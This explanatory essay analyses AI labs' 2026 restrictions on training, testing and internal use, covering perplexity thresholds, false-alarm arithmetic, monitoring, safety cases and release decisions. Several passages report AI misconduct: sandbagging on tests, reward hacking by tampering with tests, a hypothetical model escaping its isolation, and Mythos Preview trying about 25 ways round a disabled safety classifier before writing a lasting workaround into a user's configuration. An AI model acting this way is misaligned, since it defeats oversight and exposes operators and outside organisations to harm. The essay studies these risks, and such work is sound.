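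OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token (a small piece of text). Lower values are better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI calculates the figures on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices per token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
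|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to produce these answers. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the earlier abilities would appear at the values they did. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had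 predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

This admission weakens the case for using perplexity to forecast a particular danger. But it supports Pachocki's proposal, since a company that can't predict which abilities are coming has reason to stop before going beyond what it understands.

A developer can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining, without finding the right instructions for each task. Perplexity falls when training methods improve, so it reflects progress that a count of computation leaves out. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and perplexity would show their effect.

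But perplexity misses much of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. In that period OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, and its models' scores on hacking exercises rose sharply. A perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's level would have prevented almost none of this. A company could also stay within such a limit by moving its effort into reinforcement learning. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal therefore matter at least as much as perplexity.

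Comparing log-perplexity across companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the whole text is 200 for both. If the first divides the text into 250 tokens and the second into 200, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second has 1.0. This difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One remedy is to divide by the number of bytes instead, which gives both models 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested this measure.

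The shared test text would also have to be fair to every company. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a sample of code than an equally capable model trained on other material. Even OpenAI's own models may not be fully comparable with each other. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

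Outsiders also can't check figures based on private code, an objection that the Greek site InfoCom relays from TechCrunch. Microsoft is an exception, because OpenAI let it test its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample. It reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are directly comparable because Microsoft divides text the same way as OpenAI. Companies can therefore compare models if they share a test, but a binding limit would require an independent tester to hold the sample, because a company that has the text could train on it.

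A given drop in log-perplexity represents more progress at lower values, because some text is impossible to predict. No model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. If it were 0.6 for OpenAI's sample, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability near the lowest value, so limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

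It is also unclear how closely perplexity and dangerous abilities are connected. Perplexity fell and dangerous abilities grew over the same years, while nearly everything else about the models improved too, and OpenAI matched abilities to perplexity values after it had seen the results. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's mathematical results jumped but questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump. OpenAI could test the connection better by publishing its predictions for the next perplexity range before training a model that reaches it. Until then, perplexity is more convincing as a reason to examine a new model closely than as a measure of how dangerous it is.

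### The cost of false alarms

Early tests sometimes flag a model that would never have become dangerous. Suppose one training run in ten crosses a threshold, and an early test is right 80% of the time whether or not the run will cross. Out of 100 runs, 10 will cross, and the test will flag 8 of them. It will also wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of the 26 flagged runs, or 31%, will cross.

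A test that is right 95% of the time does much better. Out of 1,000 runs, it raises 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 68% of its alarms are true, but nearly a third of the pauses would still be unnecessary.

The less accurate test is still useful. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the run will cross the threshold falls from 10% to just under 3%. An alarm roughly triples the chance. That may be enough to justify tighter security or a closer look, but it is weak grounds for abandoning an expensive run.

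Testing more often reduces the margin a developer needs but raises the chance of a false alarm. If effective compute grows 64-fold, a developer runs three tests if it tests at every fourfold increase and six if it tests at every doubling. If the 80% test's errors are independent, a harmless run has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm in three tests and a 74% chance in six. The real increase is probably smaller, because a badly designed test tends to make the same mistake each time.

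A developer can save money by starting with a cheap test and using a thorough one only after an alarm. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this. Suppose the developer in the example applies a second, independent test, which is right 95% of the time, to the 26 runs with alarms. On average it confirms 7.6 of the 8 true alarms and 0.9 of the 18 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms are true. The developer now misses 2.4 of the 10 dangerous runs instead of 2. The second test also takes time, so a developer that keeps training meanwhile needs a larger margin.

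Under Anthropic's original procedure, if an alarm went off during a training run and the stronger protections were ready, the company would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the alarm proved far too cautious, Anthropic would write better tests and update its policy before resuming. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them.

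Under this procedure, a developer that has already prepared its protections loses little by switching them on after a false alarm, while an unprepared one has to stop a run that is probably harmless. The unprepared developer also has a strong incentive to conclude that the alarm was too cautious. It would help if the developer decided beforehand what evidence would justify resuming, and had someone outside the training team judge whether that evidence exists.

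### When a model recognises the test

The calculation so far assumes only ordinary test errors. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee how well its safeguards will work, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Pachocki also expects future models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained.

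A model that recognises a hacking test may still try as hard as it can, in which case the test still measures its ability. Recognition is a greater problem for tests of behaviour, because a model may follow the rules only when it thinks someone is watching. For ability tests, recognition matters mainly if the model has a reason to hide what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its overview that models could manipulate their results when told to, but that the risk of models choosing on their own to underperform deliberately did not yet appear to be significant. That assessment dates from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well before the models of 2026.

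Even moderate sandbagging would make a reassuring result much less valuable. Suppose the early test now detects only 4 of the 10 dangerous runs instead of 8, while its false alarms stay at 18. If the test raises no alarm, the chance that a run will cross falls only from 10% to 7.7%. The developer might not notice the change, because it only knows how accurate the test was on earlier models. Repeating the test would not help much, since a model that hides an ability once may do so every time.

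Developers can compare a model's score with the one forecast from smaller models. If each model in a series has done better than the last and the newest does worse, it may be sandbagging, or the test may be faulty. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for both when a score is unexpectedly low. Additional training on the task may also bring out an ability that the model did not show when asked.

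Perplexity is probably harder for a model to manipulate than its scores on dangerous tasks, because pretraining optimizes the model to predict text and the measurement doesn't depend on whether it tries to do a dangerous task. If perplexity improves sharply while scores on dangerous tasks stay flat, the developer has a reason to test again with more effort. But the developer can't conclude that the model is deliberately underperforming, since a model can get better at predicting code without getting better at biology.

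## What do restrictions on training, testing and internal use consist of?

Developers can't reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a rule that required a confident forecast would rarely stop anything. Most of the restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced between July and November 2026 were based on something else, such as an accident that had already happened or unfinished security work. Outsiders know about these restrictions almost entirely from the companies' own accounts.

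### OpenAI's pauses, July to September

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to its August post, the company fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could resume.

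The two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend the monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company first wanted to do smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The August post did not state what results would be good enough, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified the restart.

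Separately, after OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it required its strictest security for all work involving the model. On 18 August many of these jobs were still waiting to move to better-protected machines, and safety and alignment research moved first. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long the upgrade takes, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

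This matches the rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, except that OpenAI acted before confirming the rating. It is also narrower than a halt to training, because Astra work could continue on any machine that met the standard.

The standard has two main parts, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now more strongly isolates programs written by models, and it arranges its networks so that a single break-in doesn't give access to the internet. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights. It uses its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks.

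Before July, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning.

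OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A real violation could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time when hundreds of agents are working at machine speed. IT之家 reported in November that OpenAI had since built a central control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on all research jobs, so teams don't have to build their own off switches. But it shortens only the shutdown itself, and most of the delay comes from deciding whether to order one.

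OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September incident was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, as well as other uses of them with tools. The halt did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled at about the same time. Cancelling the release did not end that model's development, since OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

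### Documents and vetoes before a training run

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should have in place before it continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines don't apply to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express.

The technical part begins with training. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to tamper with the tests, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents look for such loopholes in the training tasks, and that automated graders penalise models for exploiting them. The graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

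OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and to set thresholds at which further work must stop. Developers should test the isolation by letting snapshots from the training run attack it, after analysing whether this is safe. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would be responsible for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. According to IT之家, OpenAI has begun implementing the recommendations.

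Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than using a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time, and a majority would notice it 50% of the time. In practice they would read the same documents and work for the same company, so they would tend to miss the same things. Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. The guidelines do call for people to write dissents before the run, describing how it might go wrong.

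Linking incidents to performance reviews gives managers a reason to prevent incidents, but could also discourage them from reporting any that occur. The effect depends largely on whether OpenAI penalises managers for the incident or for failing to deal with it.

OpenAI also recommends that developers keep track of every use of a model to write training data for other models or grade their work. If the model is later found to be misaligned, developers could use these records to undo its effects. Withdrawing the model would not be enough, because its successors might already have learned from it.

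### A safety case for one run

OpenAI would ideally like this documentation to become a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular step is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, car making and healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it, and counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development.

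A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. The claims state what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence might be test results, records of earlier runs or an inspection of the machines. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. If no model escaped in 1,000 tests, for example, an argument must explain why those results apply to the model in the coming run. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, suggests that the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the model causes a catastrophe. It expects that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

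A much shorter one for Heron, the invented model from earlier, might look like this. The company plans an RL run of 2 million programming and hacking tasks. Its main claim is that the chance of Heron escaping and doing serious harm outside the company is below 2%.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Heron rarely tries to leave its environment | 3 attempts in a trial run of 30,000 tasks | The full run uses the same kinds of task and reward |
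| The isolation stops nearly all attempts | None of 1,000 deliberate attacks by Heron succeeded | Heron tried as hard in these attacks as it would in the run |
| Staff would stop an escape before it did serious harm | Staff stopped 490 of 500 staged escapes in time | The staged escapes resemble real ones |

At the rate in the trial run, Heron would make about 200 attempts to leave. After 1,000 attacks without a success, the failure rate of the isolation could still be as high as 0.3%, and staff would miss 2% of escapes. At that failure rate, the expected number of harmful escapes is 200 × 0.003 × 0.02 = 0.012, or a chance of about 1.2%. This is below the limit, so the three executives could approve the run if they accept the arguments.

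The numbers make the arguments look stronger than they are. Three attempts in a trial are compatible with a true average of almost nine, which alone would raise the result to about 3.6%. The calculation also treats the isolation and the monitoring as independent, but a version of Heron clever enough to find a hole in the isolation may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If staff missed half of the real escapes, the expected number would be 0.3, and the chance of at least one harmful escape would be 26%.

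Heron also improves during the run, so the attacks before the run tested a weaker model than the one that will exist at the end. A good safety case would therefore include a point at which it expires. The company might repeat the attacks on a new snapshot every week, and stop the run if an attack succeeds or if Heron tries to leave more often than once in 10,000 tasks. The safety case would need separate claims about the theft of Heron's weights, and the chance that a foreign intelligence service succeeds in stealing them is hard to quantify.

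### How much such a case can prove

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases for frontier AI concern only the decision to deploy. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the product goes out of service. They consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

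Heron's safety case has a similar fault, even though it concerns training, because it assumes that Heron should practise hacking. A case that began earlier would cover whether Heron needs this skill at all, whether the company should remove some material from the pretraining data, and whether a different training method would make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals for separate safety cases, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this criticism because they cover only RL, but they go beyond testing a finished model, since they also address the tasks, the grading and the results of earlier runs.

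Feakins and colleagues found that one published example supports a claim directly with evidence and omits the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases for AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

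Their most important objection concerns why AI researchers recommend safety cases, which is that the method has worked in nuclear power and aviation. If the researchers adopt the name but leave out the practices that made the method work, the record of those industries is no longer a reason to trust it.

Starting earlier would improve a safety case, but the main difficulty would remain. AI developers choose the data and the rewards but don't design the resulting abilities, and often discover them afterwards, whereas aircraft engineers choose the parts and know a good deal about how each one fails. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In effect, the executives with a veto will have to decide based on incomplete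 arguments.

An incomplete argument can still justify a small step. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training before starting its largest run. Such evidence becomes less reliable as the gap between the two runs grows, so several moderate steps work better than one big one.

Mowshowitz thought that the industry would be "miles ahead" if OpenAI fully carried out its list, but that this would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards prevented it. By that standard, Heron's trial run had three incidents, and the company would have to investigate them before including them in an average meant to reassure.

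### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's scheme of 18 November extends the reviews beyond training. It has three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, when it isn't yet confident that the model will behave well, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, the model needs access to real systems, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment and on controls over what the model may do. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The review before internal deployment is particularly important because OpenAI gives up much of the isolation based on how the model behaved in tests. If the model recognised those tests and behaved better because of it, reviewers could approve a model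 that should have stayed in isolation.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is a capability gate without a fixed threshold, so OpenAI can respond to an ability that nobody anticipated, but outsiders can't say in advance which model should fail. The decisions may go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

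In August, OpenAI promised a new version of the Preparedness Framework that would bring these safeguards together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as "rewriting the whole thing". The latest published version still appears to be from April 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, and it announced the three stages in a blog post.

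OpenAI does more than its formal rules require. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, but the company now monitors the training of less capable ones, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the reports on a model's safeguards guide decisions about deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal use only where a model might get around the company's oversight.

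### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic described its first pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026. It said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had disclosed the break-ins during its evaluations a month earlier. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks and the machines on which the model attempts them. A developer can remove the most dangerous environments and continue training with the others, which is less disruptive than stopping a whole run.

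The delay to pretraining, announced on 30 November, applies to a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic wants to protect its weights better and improve alignment before pretraining starts. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on computers with tightly restricted access. It is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to include early decisions of the kind made about these.

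A model takes no actions during pretraining, so the delay mainly protects against theft. It also gives the company time to change the training data, which is much harder once the model has learned from it.

Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to any new model that advances the frontier. For two weeks after training ends, the company won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. If such a model finished training on 1 March, Anthropic's researchers could not have it design a better training method for its successor until 15 March. They could have it look for weaknesses in the company's security or help study misaligned behaviour, once they had confirmed it was safe to use internally.

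Exempting safety research is sensible, since delaying it would partly defeat the rule's purpose, but some work advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a better way to grade programming tasks could reduce cheating and also make the next model a better programmer. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides how to classify such work. Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment.

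The rule probably slows research very little. If a new model makes researchers 20% faster than the previous one did, they lose the equivalent of about 2.3 days by going 14 days without it. The main benefit is time to examine the model before it influences its successor. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimate of how long thorough tests take, 14 days may be just enough if the first results raise no questions.

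### Rules at other developers

Google DeepMind had carried out safety case reviews before external launches, and in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) it announced that it would extend them to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. When a model reaches a warning level, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025).

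Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to a core research team if a model's risk is rated high, and to a small number of experts if it is rated critical. This restricts internal use, but the framework does not require a model to pass a separate test before employees start using it.

For xAI, METR's survey listed only conditions for halting deployment. Whether they apply to a model that only xAI's employees use depends on what "deployment" means. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses the word for both releasing a system and applying it to real-world tasks, which would include most internal work. If a company uses the word only for release, its conditions for halting deployment don't cover internal use. These rules all date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

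### What triggers a restriction

Measured capability was the main trigger for only one of the 2026 pauses, the pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter security standard.

| Restriction in 2026 | Trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: frontier models may not run code or reach the internet on research computers | Incident | Approval of each piece of work |
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause of RL on models meant for release | Incident, and early evidence about Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
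| OpenAI, until 28 August: largest RL run on hold | Incident, and early evidence about Astra | Evidence from smaller-scale training |
| OpenAI, August: Astra work paused on machines below the new standard | Possible Critical cyber ability | Move to machines that meet the standard |
| Anthropic, August: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Probably the break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks, for the RL environments |
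| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of the most capable models | Incident | 11 days of safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of the next model | Unfinished security and alignment work | Anthropic's judgement in January |
| Anthropic, trial rule: use of a new model to improve later ones | The model advances the frontier | 14 days |

An incident is strong evidence that the safeguards were too weak, and a rule triggered by incidents doesn't require anyone to interpret a test score. But such a rule can't prevent the first incident, and it works only if somebody notices the incident. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only a week after it had ended.

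Unfinished security work can justify a pause in training before anything goes wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The weakness is that the company itself decides when the work is finished, and Anthropic hasn't published the standard it will use in January.

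Capability still matters to most of these decisions, because it determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Two of the rules compare a model's capability with that of other models, so a developer can apply them without estimating where danger begins. OpenAI monitors models at least as capable as Sol, and Anthropic's wait applies to models that are better than any before. But a relative rule treats all improvement alike, so a model that is much better at mathematics and no better at hacking may face the same restriction.

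### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a model to produce output) that it covers, although this varies considerably between jobs. An RL run also uses computing to adjust the weights, and monitoring doesn't add to that part. If inference makes up 70% of a run's computing, monitoring all of it increases the total by 14%, so a 50-day run would take 57 days on the same number of chips.

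A two-week pause would delay the same run by twice as much as monitoring would, but the pause happens only once. Monitoring delays every run, so over three such runs it would add 21 days.

Monitoring also takes staff time. If a company's models carry out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 sets off a false high-priority alarm, staff must review ten false alarms a day. If they clear only five within the time limit, they have to pause the other five jobs, even though those jobs are doing nothing wrong. The company can reduce the number of false alarms by making the monitors less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations.

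The companies have published little about the cost of the pauses. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said that the September halt had come at a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It gave no figure for either. Chips that can't be used to train one model may be able to do other work, so the loss may be smaller than the cost of leaving them idle.

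According to WPXI, Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The delay would reduce the lead by that much only if competitors kept their pace and Anthropic couldn't make up the time. Its small-scale research continues during the wait, which could help it do so.

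Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI. But the rise is weak evidence about the cost, because MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at that day's close, which Tech Trenches notes forced index funds to buy. Anthropic had warned investors in October that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue.

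## What is gained and lost by restricting development instead of deployment?

Anthropic used both kinds of restriction in 2026. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release for about four months, and it later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company lost time in both cases, but while it withheld Mythos, its staff and partners still had a powerful model to use. Delaying the pretraining means there will be no new model for anyone to use, steal or study until January at the earliest.

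| | Withholding a finished model | Halting the training of a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it can prevent | Misuse by customers and the public | Theft, accidents in training and tests, misuse by staff, faster AI research, and any later misuse by customers |
| What the developer knows when it decides | Test results for the model itself | Forecasts, and tests of earlier models or snapshots |
| Correcting a decision that was too bold | The developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights | The developer can stop the run, but the weights it has already produced remain |
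| Correcting a decision that was too cautious | Days | Weeks or months, because the training still has to happen |
| Who bears the cost | Customers wait, and the company loses sales of a model it has paid for | Customers wait, and the company also loses the use of the model in its own work |
| What people learn | The company and its testers learn about the model; the public learns what they disclose | Nobody learns about the new model, but researchers have more time to study existing ones |

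As long as the company hosts the model itself, a restriction on release is easier to correct than a restriction on development. The company could in theory undo a decision to train a model by deleting the weights, but it would be destroying something it had just spent a great deal of money on, and deletion would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

The developer also knows more when it decides whether to release a model than when it decides whether to train one. OpenAI needed 25 days from its first warning about Astra to confirm a Critical rating, even though it could test the model. A forecast made before training probably couldn't have settled whether Astra would reach that rating.

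Customers who know about a withheld model miss it immediately, but when training starts late, they miss nothing until the date the model would have gone on sale. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's products kept arriving in the autumn of 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. People who might have benefited from a delayed model also lose out. Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research, and OpenAI lists treatments for disease among its reasons to keep building smarter models.

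### The case for restricting only release

Safety researchers need capable models to study, as OpenAI argued in its first Preparedness Framework. Some kinds of misbehaviour appear only in models able to carry them out. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes an example from Claude Mythos Preview. A user had asked it to move some code, but the safety classifier that approves its commands was out of service. Over about 70 exchanges, Mythos tried roughly 25 techniques for running commands anyway. Finally, it tried to write a lasting workaround into the user's configuration files. Nobody had designed this as a test, and a weaker model might have given up after the first few attempts.

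Developers also learned from the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its cyber evaluations had made it less certain. But the break-ins affected Hugging Face and three other organisations that had not agreed to take part. The need for capable models is also a weaker argument against a short halt than against a long one, because researchers can continue to study the latest existing model during a halt and are unlikely to have finished with Mythos or Astra after six weeks.

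Another argument is that defenders can use a new model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic acted on this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to a hand-picked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Epoch AI found that the model was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in code, so it had a lot to offer these companies.

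The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders have 16 weeks before attackers get a similar model. Fixing 50 flaws a week would leave 200 at the end, while fixing 10 a week would leave 840. Defenders also lose part of their advantage if the restricted model leaks, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview on its first day.

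This argument assumes that attackers will get the ability sooner or later, which is reasonable when several companies are close to it. But the first company to train the model may cause attackers to get the ability earlier. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A fair estimate of the defenders' head start would subtract any time attackers gain this way.

A company can also learn from gradual release how its safeguards work in practice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April with new filters against cyberattacks, which it wanted to try on a weaker model before releasing Mythos-class models widely. According to Mowshowitz, the company looked for three kinds of request: prohibited requests, which rarely have a harmless purpose; high-risk requests that also have legitimate uses; and common, less risky requests. It blocked the first two kinds by default and let security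 professionals apply for an exemption.

Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public. The plan seems to have worked, although the company hasn't shown how much it learned from Opus 4.7. In November it found that its filters were inadequate for newer models, so its experience with one generation of models was not enough for the next.

Society can also adapt to a series of modest improvements more easily than to one large one. But this is as much an argument against withholding models for long as against halting training. In a test of attacks on version 147 of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 achieved a full exploit in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72%. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, Anthropic put two models on general sale, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and both were far behind Mythos Preview at hacking. Most of the jump therefore reached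 the public in one step when Fable 5 arrived, apart from what its filters blocked.

Halting training could also cause a sudden jump. During a halt, researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep installing chips. The first training run afterwards can use all of these improvements at once, and testers never get to examine the models that would have come in between. The longer the halt, the larger the jump. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, it would grow by a factor of 1.3 in six weeks, 3 in six months and 81 in two years.

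A six-week delay is therefore too short to cause much of a jump. After a longer delay, a developer could catch up in several steps, testing a new model after each, although competition might tempt it to skip some. The objection is strongest against a halt of several years that covers only large training runs and lets research and chip-building continue.

The same process of catching up reduces the benefit of a halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median was only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work Anthropic does during those weeks.

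### The case against training in private

A company that keeps training models but withholds them has abilities the public lacks and may not know about. METR objected in 2025 that developers who announce models only at release expose people to risks without their knowledge or consent. It gave the example of an image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. If people don't know that such a model exists, they won't know how much to distrust pictures, and anyone with access can fool them.

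A company that withholds a model can still tell the public what the model can do. Anthropic did this in April, when it published a chart showing that Opus 4.7 scored below the withheld Mythos Preview. METR recommended this kind of disclosure, along with much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that employees could report a company that hid something. It added that companies need not disclose everything, since some details would help thieves.

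Outsiders found it hard to tell how capable Mythos was. Epoch AI explains that some people who compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were talking about a version earlier than the April one. Many of the first benchmarks were also so easy for both models that a large difference in skill barely affected the scores. Anthropic does not publish charts for every model, and by October it had several unreleased models that outsiders knew almost nothing about until METR's researchers saw their results.

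A company with a model that doubles the pace of its research, or that can break into most computers, has an advantage over everyone else even if it discloses everything about the model. It also decides who else may share that advantage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that could use it for defence, which was a sensible choice, but few outsiders had any say in it. This concentration of power gets worse the longer a release restriction lasts, and the company could come to depend on models it never intends to sell.

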